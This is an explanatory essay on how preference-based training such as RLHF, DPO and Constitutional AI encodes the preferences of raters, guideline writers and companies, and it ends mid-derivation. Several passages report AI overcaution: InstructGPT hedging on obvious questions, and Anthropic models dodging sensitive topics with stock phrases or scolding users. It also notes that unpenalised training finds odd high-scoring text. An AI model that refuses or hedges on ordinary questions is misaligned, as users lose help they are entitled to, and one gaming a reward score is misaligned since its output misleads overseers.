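# Whose preferences are encoded by preference-based model training

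## How preference training works and what a rater's choice is taken to mean

Preference-based training adjusts a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using judgements about which of several answers is better. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent, but it also leads the model to reproduce the false, abusive and useless passages in that text. Developers therefore train the model further on judgements of its answers, so that it gives the favoured kind more often. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces to a combination of ideas from economics, philosophy and optimal control.

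The judgements come from raters, also called annotators or labelers in research papers. Many are paid contractors, but users can also act as raters when an application has them choose between two answers. Whose preferences the finished model reflects depends on who the raters are, what instructions they are given and how the training method combines their choices when they disagree.

Developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write down everything a good answer should be. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can state rules for it. Judging is also easier than writing. Someone who could not write a good poem, for example, can often say which of two is better.

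### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard example of the whole sequence is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with GPT-3, a model that had only learned to predict text. Raters wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The team's models then produced four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and raters ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons, each recording that one answer beat another, and a ranking of nine yields 36, so there were many more comparisons than prompts.

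The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts, as a single number, how well raters would like a given answer to a prompt. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers that scored well. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest resulting model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

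Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the answer a rater chooses is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and that all of the answers may be wrong. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. Answer A then gets the same win whether a rater found it slightly clearer than answer B or found B dangerous.

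To turn wins and losses into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

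Suppose that 100 raters compare the same two answers and 70 choose A. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, developers minimise the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. With 70 choices one way and 30 the other, the minimum lies where σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals 0.7, and solving for the gap gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

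If 90 of the 100 raters had chosen A, the gap between the scores would be ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will pick A, as Ouyang and colleagues describe it. Only gaps matter, because adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A real reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen. It generalises from a sparse sample of comparisons across many prompts, so it rarely reproduces the split on any one comparison exactly.

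### Training against the score under a penalty

Training could now simply push the language model towards the highest score. The trouble is that the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling the ones raters compared, and unrestricted training tends to turn up strange text that scores well by mistake. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as follows:

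maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

In this formula, x is a prompt and y is an answer. π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over π's answers, and equals zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how strongly the formula penalizes this movement. The penalty keeps the model where its scores are reliable. It also preserves some variety, because without it training can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

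The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best model is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Training, in other words, takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score.

The example of the 100 raters shows what β does. Let the starting model give A and B equally often, and let no other answer be possible. With β at 1, the score gap of 0.85 makes A 2.3 times as likely as B, so the trained model gives A 70% of the time, which happens to match the raters' split. At 0.5 the figure is 84%. At 0.1 it is 99.98%, and the answer that 30 raters preferred has all but vanished. The comparisons are the same in each case, and the developer's choice of β makes the difference. (Some authors define β the other way up. For Halpern and colleagues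 a large β means a weak penalty, and they warn that even a small gap in scores can then move a large amount of probability.)

### The same optimum without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in order to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from the exact solution above and solve it for the score instead of the model:

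r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Any score can therefore be read off from the model that is optimal for it. The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains gives the probability of a rater's choice in terms of the language model and its starting point alone, and fitting that expression to the comparisons gives the DPO loss:

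Loss = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))]

The answer the rater preferred is y_w, the "winner", and the one the rater rejected is y_l, the "loser". The average runs over the recorded comparisons. This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with larger changes for pairs the current model ranks in the wrong order. For the 70–30 example, with β at 1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the loss is smallest when the model gives A 70% of the time, as before.

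The equivalence between RLHF and DPO assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and that training reaches the optimum. During training, RLHF keeps generating and scoring new answers, while DPO works through a fixed set of comparisons. DPO therefore needs less computation and makes it easy to reuse a public dataset, in which the raters may have been judging another model's answers.

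### What the formulas leave out

Neither the Bradley–Terry formula nor the DPO loss contains a variable for who made the judgement. Each training record contains only a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Halpern and colleagues start with a rater, i, drawn at random from a population, and define the probability that A beats B as the share of that population who prefer A. After that step, i no longer appears. They write that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and conflicts between them as noise around a shared truth. The gap between the scores of A and B would be 0.85 if a hundred raters each chose A seven times in ten, and also if 70 raters always chose A and 30 always chose B.

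The rater's identity and instructions are both examples of what researchers call hidden context, meaning anything that affected a judgement but is missing from the training data. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the final models. The same person could correctly choose A under one instruction and B under the other, and the three-part record would not show why. Ouyang and colleagues also note that their raters had not written most of the prompts and could misread what the user wanted. Lambert's *Lecture 8* adds the rater's psychology and culture, the design of the screen and the framing of the question, all of which a reward model compresses into one number along with helpfulness, honesty, tone and length.

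Developers could keep this information, and some research methods use it, but the standard formulas and the datasets used with them leave it out.

### Human comparisons in 2026

The rater can also be a language model. In AI feedback, developers show the model two answers and ask it which is better, usually with a written principle to apply. Some companies gather these principles into a document they call a constitution. The resulting comparisons go into the same formulas as human ones. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, reports that AI feedback became the default after some early debate. Cost is one obvious reason, since Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI comparison less than one cent.

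Leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert, and later studies have found that the best mixture sends difficult cases to people and most of the rest to a model. A rule of thumb among practitioners is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but have biases that training builds into the model. This rule rests more on received wisdom than on measurement. Calling a judgement biased also assumes there is a correct answer, which is missing when raters differ over values. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models.

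Developers also use comparisons of either kind alongside rewards that a program can check. A maths problem may have a known solution, and code can be tested. Training on such "verifiable rewards" needs no rater to say which answer is better, though somebody still has to decide what earns a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a developer may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness, and that being able to check an answer does not settle how much each should count.

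*JudgmentBench* (2026) names pairwise comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant sources of training signal for tasks without a checkable answer. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one and combines into a score. Some studies report better results from rubrics, but direct comparisons are scarce because few datasets contain both kinds of judgement from the same experts on the same tasks. Rubrics also change whose preferences count, since the person who writes the criteria does much of what the rater did. Human comparisons matter most where no answer is simply correct, as with the tone of a reply or the handling of a contested subject, and people's values tend to differ on these matters.

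### Three roles for a rater

The mathematics takes a rater's choice as given and does not establish why a developer should act on it. A rater may prefer answer A while the company's own staff prefer B. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the question of who is right has three possible replies, each of which gives the rater a different role.

Under *extension*, raters stand in for the designers. The designers have views about good answers but no time to judge thousands of cases, so they hire people to judge as they would. A rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, and they have no reason to hesitate before overruling it.

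Under *evidence*, raters provide information the designers lacked. It may be about a fact, such as whether a stated medicine dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether a word is offensive. Designers who ignore such a judgement because they dislike it make an error of reasoning, like a pollster who throws out an unwelcome survey.

Under *authority*, the raters' judgement gives the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not it is correct by some other standard. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A single contractor has no such standing, so Coyne sets two conditions: the raters must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer probably has to consent to being bound by them. One objection is that the raters do not seem independent, because the developer hires them and writes the questions. Coyne replies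 that governments also set up agencies that operate independently of them. This shows that such a delegation is possible, but it might be less secure for raters, since many independent agencies are backed by statute and a panel of raters would normally have only the company's word.

Each role calls for a different way of running the work. The table follows Coyne's analysis, with evidence split into its two kinds.

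| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own answers, or measure agreement among raters | One majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence of facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement among raters | One majority label is usually enough |
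| Evidence of community views | A representative sample, or people with a good sense of those views | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither check fits | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither check fits | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

The 70 to 30 split shows why the last two columns vary. If the raters are extending the designers' judgement, the 30 have probably misread the policy, and the developer can retrain or replace them. If they are reporting a fact, the 30 are probably wrong. Coyne appeals here to the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician who showed that a majority is more reliable than a single judge when each judge is independent and more often right than wrong. If they are reporting what a community thinks, the split itself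 is the finding, and reporting only that "the community prefers A" discards the information the developer paid for. If they are exercising authority, the 30 have lost a vote. Measuring agreement cannot settle whether they should lose every such vote or whether a minority group deserves extra weight on questions that affect it most, because that is a question of political morality.

A developer might hope to have several of these at once. Coyne thinks evidence and authority can go together, as they do in a jury, whose verdict is binding both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random. Extension and evidence usually compete, since matching the designers' opinion is a different goal from matching the facts, but they coincide when the designers want to follow the facts or the community.

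Raters cannot both extend a developer's views and have authority of their own. A developer who wants raters to extend its views will select people who agree with it, train them on worked examples and correct them when they stray. Each of these steps reduces the independence on which the raters' authority depends. The conflict remains even if the developer wants whatever the public wants. The raters' decisions are only advice as long as the developer keeps the right to overrule them. Once it gives up that right, the raters have authority and no longer stand in for the developer.

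The formulas fit all of these roles equally well. Coyne lists the DPO paper among several that take preference data for granted and are consistent with any of the three roles, so the role has to be inferred from how a company selects, instructs and checks its raters. Published projects often give conflicting evidence about it. An instruction to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves unclear whether a rater should apply company policy, personal judgement or the standards of the community, and different raters may interpret it differently. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters often disagree, which is plausible but untested. The argument is based on a reading of published papers, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions change what raters do.

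The same classification applies to AI feedback. When a company writes the principles and a language model applies them, the choice of principles extends the designers' views. The model's interpretation of a word such as "harmful" comes from the human writing it was trained on and works more like evidence. If a representative body of citizens chose the principles, the model would extend the citizens' judgement.

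Coyne proposes that developers stop asking raters for one overall verdict and run a separate process for each quality. Designers could settle matters of style themselves, since the product is theirs. Experts would judge medical accuracy, and a sample of the community would report what is offensive. A representative panel would have the authority to decide whether a chatbot should take a stand on a political controversy or decline to answer. This would cost more than current practice, and somebody would still have to decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict, for instance when the most accurate answer is also offensive. Coyne accepts this, and notes that a single overall score already contains such a weighting without stating it.

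Mixing the roles can also obscure who is responsible for a harmful answer. If a company publicly presents its raters as independent experts or as the voice of the public, but selects and corrects them to match its own views, some of the responsibility appears to pass to the raters. Coyne calls this misattribution and considers it especially serious because the company has kept most of the control.

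## Company records: who rates, who instructs and who writes the principles

The fullest public accounts of how companies choose, instruct and check their raters are research papers published in 2022 by OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Companies have published little on the subject since then, and Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of preference-based training.

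### The path of one comparison

Customers wrote most of the prompts behind the responses that raters compared in training InstructGPT. About 80% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for their reward model came from people trying out OpenAI's models on a web page called the Playground, and raters wrote the rest. A recurring notice told these customers that OpenAI could train on what they typed. The team used at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal information. For most of the project, customers came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, so the people whose prompts shaped the dataset skewed towards those connected to the company.

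For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic asked crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. Because these raters wrote the prompts themselves, they knew what their questions meant, which InstructGPT's raters often had to guess. But people may reward replies that agree with them. Lambert credits John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's authors, with inspiring the question of whether the person who asks should also judge. Giving the two roles to different people makes long conversations impractical, because the conversation cannot continue until somebody has picked a reply.

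A model then writes the answers that raters compare. Most of those used for InstructGPT came from models already trained on the raters' writing, so the answers reflected the raters' taste even before the comparisons. Anthropic mainly used models with 52 billion parameters and, in the last phase, replaced them about once a week.

Raters usually work through a labour vendor, which recruits and pays them. The developer writes the instructions or agrees them with the vendor. In the contracts that Lambert describes, the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a small contract of about $500,000. The developer and vendor use the early weeks to adjust the task, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. Some of the discarded work is careless, but some may come from raters who read the task differently before the developer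 had settled what it wanted.

Companies continue to filter comparisons after receiving them. Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the worker had marked the weakest level of preference, and OpenAI dropped ties. Both choices remove evidence that two answers were about equally good.

OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT but not the comparisons. Anthropic released its comparisons, and each entry contains two versions of a conversation, one ending in the preferred reply and one in the rejected reply. The table shows what the two papers report about each step and how much of that information is in Anthropic's public file.

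| Step | InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 data | Recorded in Anthropic's public file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt author | Customers (about 80%) and raters | The rater | No |
| Source of answers | Mostly models trained on raters' own answers | Anthropic's models | Only the broad type of model |
| Rater | About 40 contractors | About 30 regular workers and a larger pool | No |
| Instruction writer | OpenAI's researchers | Anthropic's researchers | Only whether the task was helpfulness or harmlessness |
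| Labour vendor | Upwork and Scale AI | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | No |
| Filter | Screening test, removal of ties | Spot checks of writing, removal of weak preferences | No |

Readers cannot tell from this file whether, for example, older raters preferred different answers. Anthropic surveyed its workers about their backgrounds, but the survey was anonymous and the company kept the replies separate from anything that identified a worker.

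### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data. Candidates took a four-part test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues did the same flagging and ranking themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them, with a soft cutoff of 75%. They also graded the written replies, looking for an average of about six out of seven. They used the question about topics and cultural groups in place of demographic selection, which they said they could not use for legal reasons.

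A test like this removes careless people, but also careful people who judge differently from the researchers. The published figures don't show how many of each OpenAI turned away.

Some evidence suggests that screening labelers mattered less than one might expect. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors, gave them no screening test and used none of their work for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group, and its members agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time against 73%. OpenAI also divided its training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. But everyone in these tests came through the same vendors and worked for the same company, so the results are weak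 evidence about people outside that labour pool.

An agreement rate of 73% means that two raters chose differently more than a quarter of the time. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so they usually could not tell which ones raters would disagree on. They acknowledged that following the average rater might be wrong when raters disagree, for instance where a text mostly affects a minority group.

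Nineteen labelers, about half the workforce, answered a voluntary demographic survey. Roughly three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree. By nationality, 22% (four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with the rest from seven other countries. These figures describe one small team from early in the method's history and do not show who rates current models.

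Ouyang and colleagues listed the groups whose preferences their model was aligned to. They named the labelers first, then wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they had written the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Through them, they added, the model was also aligned to OpenAI. They listed the customers too, and warned that a customer may want something its own users do not, such as a product that keeps people online for as long as possible. They did not argue that any of these groups was the right one to align to.

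The instructions are still the example Lambert uses in 2026. In the published excerpts, which come from the final evaluations, raters were told not to assume that "football" means the American game. They were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, except when an answer was much more helpful and only slightly worse in the other respects, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This leaves room for personal taste, but only as raters apply it when imagining a particular kind of product.

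InstructGPT's habit of hedging may have come partly from an instruction to its raters. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged like this partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what is known. Raters would then have favoured cautious answers, and the model would have learned to hedge even when the outcome was obvious. They did not test this explanation. If they are right, the evasiveness that users noticed reflected OpenAI's guidelines more than the raters' own preferences.

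### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training technique and said they did not aim to define "helpful" or "harmless". They mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. They began with American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found that about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. They kept the workers whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, and hired more people through Upwork, because they conjectured that people who write well and ask interesting questions probably judge answers well too. This selection probably favours educated people who are fluent in English.

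When the researchers later judged a sample of the same comparisons, they and the crowdworkers picked the same answer only about 63% of the time. At that rate, a typical Anthropic worker would have missed OpenAI's soft cutoff, although the two companies' tasks differed enough to make the comparison rough. When Anthropic tried having workers review each other's conversations, those who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because the choice between replies was harder. Anthropic did not use agreement as a test because removing people with low scores would have penalised them for attempting harder conversations.

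The workers' freedom to interpret had limits. They saw basic instructions on the screen, and a longer page described a good assistant as one that helps as a friend or an expert would, stays polite, refuses clearly bad requests and never gets credit for making up facts. Researchers also guided the most regular workers every day over Slack, a messaging service, and discussed difficult cases with them there. Coyne classes this project as one that used raters for evidence, but thinks the Slack channel weakens that classification because it mixed the researchers' judgement with the raters' own, though perhaps unavoidably. Workers did not always follow the guidance, and often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, even though the company had told them that lying is not helpful.

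In the harmlessness half of the data, workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, then chose the *more* harmful of two replies. Training treated the other reply as preferred. A "preferred" answer here is therefore one that a rater judged less harmful than the alternative, but no one had said it was good.

Models trained on this data tended to dodge sensitive questions with stock phrases. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed the problem to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and thought that having workers pick the worse reply might have contributed. For their new tests, they told workers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over one that avoided the subject. The gap in harmlessness scores between Anthropic's helpful-only model and its helpful-and-harmless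 model was much smaller than in the earlier paper. The company had also moved its testing to a different vendor, Surge AI, so the new instruction may not explain the whole change. Both papers present their scores as crowdworkers' preferences, and the scores alone don't show that the workers were given different instructions.

### Rating work since 2022

Rating has since become more professional. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, wrote about reporters who worked for Outlier, a platform that Scale AI launched in 2023 and whose customers included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Some were starting their careers and others had more than ten years' experience. Several took the work to supplement or replace a shrinking income from journalism.

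The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes four more cases. Darius Osborne checked AI-generated videos for Meta. Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI correcting transcriptions, fact-checking its chatbot Grok and flagging unnatural phrasing or tone, including in Hindi and Urdu. Bisma Farooq did piecework for Invisible Technologies, much of it anonymising images and identifying languages. Bettina Blass wrote rules to teach a German start-up's tool to turn press releases into news stories. Most of this is editing and quality control, and none of the four described a job that was mainly choosing between two answers.

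The cases suggest a change in whose standards enter training. Khan said that many of the people at xAI had a background in writing or the humanities and that the person who hired her was a former reporter. A journalist who marks down an unsourced claim is applying journalism's norms, which may differ from an ordinary user's preferences. Blass went from judging output to writing the instructions. There are too few interviews to tell how common either kind of work is. Job titles are a poor guide to what people did, since "AI training" covered everything from blurring faces to drafting editorial rules.

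Companies keep private much of the information that would show whose preferences their models encode. According to Lambert, by 2026 no developer of an open model (one that anyone can download) had released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases are the HelpSteer datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. Developers withhold data partly for commercial secrecy and partly because vendors' default contract terms often forbid buyers to publish the data they bought. Lambert lists as open questions who the professional raters of the most popular models are and how their workplace affects their choices.

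### When guidelines and raters disagree

Detailed guidelines make raters more consistent, but critics object that they do so by suppressing what raters know. In *The disciplinary soul of AI*, Ahmed (2026) describes spending time with six annotators in Bangladesh, three Hindu and three Muslim, as they scored more than 4,000 posts about religious conflict for toxicity from one to ten. One post said in Bengali that the hijab and peace were hard to combine, and that readers should pick one and ban the other. The scoring questions covered threats of bodily harm and attacks on a named group. The post contained neither, so the rules suggested a two or a three. The annotator recognised it as the sort of sentence that had preceded real violence, but she had no way to record that on the form.

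Ahmed blames secular assumptions built into the categories and also criticizes majority voting. In a review of more than 300 papers, Ahmed's team found that researchers commonly treat the majority's label as the truth and delete the dissenting one as noise. If only one of three annotators understands a religious threat, this practice deletes that annotator's label.

This evidence comes from a small group whose task was not comparing chatbot answers. But a comparison records only which answer won, so it leaves even less room for the annotator's knowledge than a ten-point scale does. Annotators like these were also involved in chatbot training, as some respondents to InstructGPT's labeler survey were Bangladeshi.

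There is still a serious case for guidelines. Coyne argues that when raters extend the designers' judgement, the developer keeps full responsibility for the result. Giving raters independence spreads that responsibility and could leave nobody answerable when a model does harm. The company's claim over the style of its own product is another reason for guidelines. Consistent rules also have a practical advantage, because outsiders can read and dispute them, which they can't do with thousands of unexplained hunches.

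The argument works better for tone than for the hijab post. In that case the annotator knew something the rule writers did not, and holding the company accountable afterwards would not have added that knowledge to the dataset. Accountability also depends on companies publishing their guidelines. Otherwise, outsiders can blame a company for a bad answer but cannot tell whether it came from a bad rule, a misread rule or a rater's own opinion. Companies could meet part of Ahmed's objection by asking raters for two entries, one following the policy and one giving their own view. This would cost more, but would at least show where the two differ.

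### Constitutional AI

A company can also have a language model judge answers. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in December 2022, people still compared answers for helpfulness, but a model compared them for harmlessness. The researchers wrote 16 principles that the model used to revise answers in the first stage and another 16 that it used to compare answers in the second.

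In the first stage, a model rewrote its own answers. The researchers started with a model that human comparisons had trained to be helpful and nothing else, so it would assist with almost any request. They gave it prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it complied. They then gave it an instruction, drawn at random from the list, to criticise its answer, and it wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Given a matching instruction to revise the answer, it advised against the idea. The model criticised and revised its answer four times for each of about 183,000 prompts. Crowdworkers had written about 42,000 of these and a language model had written the rest. The researchers then trained a fresh model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

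In the second stage, this new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers then give a separate model, the judge, a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, both answers and one randomly chosen principle. Under one such principle, the judge has to pick the less harmful answer, favouring what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. The researchers use the probability the judge assigns to each option as the label. A label of 80% for answer A therefore records the judge's uncertainty, unlike a human label that records only which answer won.

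The team trained one reward model on 183,000 of these AI labels and 135,000 human comparisons about helpfulness. It then used the model for reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF. AI judgements made up more than half of the data, but people had written many of the prompts, all the principles and the worked examples that showed the AI judge what to do.

In a variant, the judge model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. This pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Wider ranges had made the trained model's answers more extreme. The researchers therefore set the recorded strength of these preferences themselves, based on which results they liked.

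Bai and colleagues adjusted the principles in the same way. Overtrained models scolded users or responded to almost any provocation by telling them they were valued and cared for. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. The number of principles made no clear difference to harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues said they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work and adapt it to where a model would be used.

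Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than the older ones at a given level of helpfulness. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because the workers had instructions to prefer answers that were not evasive, which Constitutional AI aimed to produce. The older models had learned from workers who had no such instruction.

Bai and colleagues defended the approach partly as a gain in openness, because anyone can read 16 principles, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out their combined effect, even when a company publishes them. They also argued that developers inevitably choose principles, whether or not they write them down. Both points seem right, but when a principle appeals to a "wise" and "ethical" person, the decision depends mostly on what the judge associates with those words.

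### Company constitutions and specifications

Short lists have since grown into long public documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines but not the company's fixed limits. The stated goals include benefiting humanity, preventing serious harm and maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate". The document therefore openly gives weight to a company interest that raters and users may not share.

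For this February 2025 version, OpenAI drew on comments about the first edition and on pilot studies with about 1,000 people, who reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI decided how to use their advice. It said that early results had led to some changes, but that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The company has continued to revise the document.

OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec much better than those of the previous May, on a set of difficult prompts that models and human experts had written together. It attributed most of the gain to better training and some to changes in the rules. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how it uses the Spec in training. When it published the first edition in May 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidance for researchers and data labelers, and was working on ways for models to learn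 from the text directly. When labelers use the Spec as guidance, it serves as a rater's manual, and human raters still make the comparisons.

Anthropic has replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Amanda Askell, who also worked on both 2022 papers, is the lead author of the January 2026 version. Anthropic said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, and that Claude uses the text to produce training material, including rankings of possible answers. The company has also experimented with principles drawn from the public, but its own staff wrote this document. At both companies, the main authors are employees, and the people consulted could not bind the companies.

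### Whose preferences an AI judge applies

Someone or something must interpret a written principle to decide which of two answers is better. In the main experiments of Bai and colleagues, the judge was a model trained only to predict text, so its interpretation of harm came from that text and the researchers' worked examples. When the judge reasoned in writing, the team used a model already trained to be helpful on crowdworkers' comparisons. Their views on helpfulness could then affect which answers the judge called harmless, although none of the crowdworkers had rated harmlessness for this purpose.

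Anthropic's team checked its AI judges against 438 comparisons for which its researchers had decided the right answer. Models scored well over 90% on the 221 older comparisons, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, including some that treated an evasive reply as the worse choice. A judge counted as accurate when it agreed with the researchers. OpenAI had applied much the same standard when it screened its contractors.

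The wording of a prompt can also change whose preferences an AI judge is meant to apply. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes two prompts for such a judge. One describes the model as an expert rater and instructs it to use its "overall judgement" about whether a response is harmful, so it relies on whatever sense of harm it acquired in training. The other instructs it to predict which of two answers readers of the discussion site Reddit are more likely to upvote, so it estimates that group's taste, which may favor an entertaining answer over a sound one.

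The wording of the first prompt closely follows the instructions that Anthropic gave its crowdworkers in 2022, including the advice to consider the response carefully and the list of questions to "ask yourself". Guidance written for a few dozen people appears to have been lightly edited into a prompt for a model that can label any number of answers.

For UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 score answers written by a range of other models. Lambert explains that developers turn the scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower one. Many new teams use data of this kind or ready-made reward models. GPT-4 had itself been trained with RLHF, so a small developer that trains on its scores takes on some of the preferences of OpenAI's raters and of the people who wrote their guidelines. The developer can look up which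 model did the scoring and what prompt it received, but not who the raters were, how many there were or what OpenAI had told them.

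## What the mathematics says about disagreement

A developer who knew exactly who its raters were would still have to combine their judgements into one model. Social choice theory, a field between economics and mathematics that grew out of the study of elections, studies how to combine judgements like these. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have applied it to preference training and found that the standard method works like a particular voting rule, although developers usually describe it as estimating how good each answer is.

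### The vote inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the central result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In their setting, how much a person likes an answer a depends on a itself and on a hidden context z, such as the rater's identity or instructions. For any two answers a and b, the data contain only p(a, b), the share of judgements in which raters preferred a to b, averaged over every value of z.

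The Borda count of an answer is its average share across all the answers it could face:

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b p(a, b)

Here n is the number of possible answers, and comparing an answer with itself counts as a half. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a fitted reward model scores answer a above answer b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

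The theorem describes an idealised case with one prompt, a finite list of answers, and unlimited comparisons between pairs picked uniformly at random. It also assumes the reward model can give each answer any score without affecting the others. Halpern and colleagues give a version in which some answers come up more often than others. The Borda count then weights each opposing answer by how often it comes up.

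The proof rests on one equation. At the scores that fit the data best, a small change to any single score cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative with respect to r(a) is zero. Working out that derivative (and ignoring a small technical penalty on large scores) gives

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

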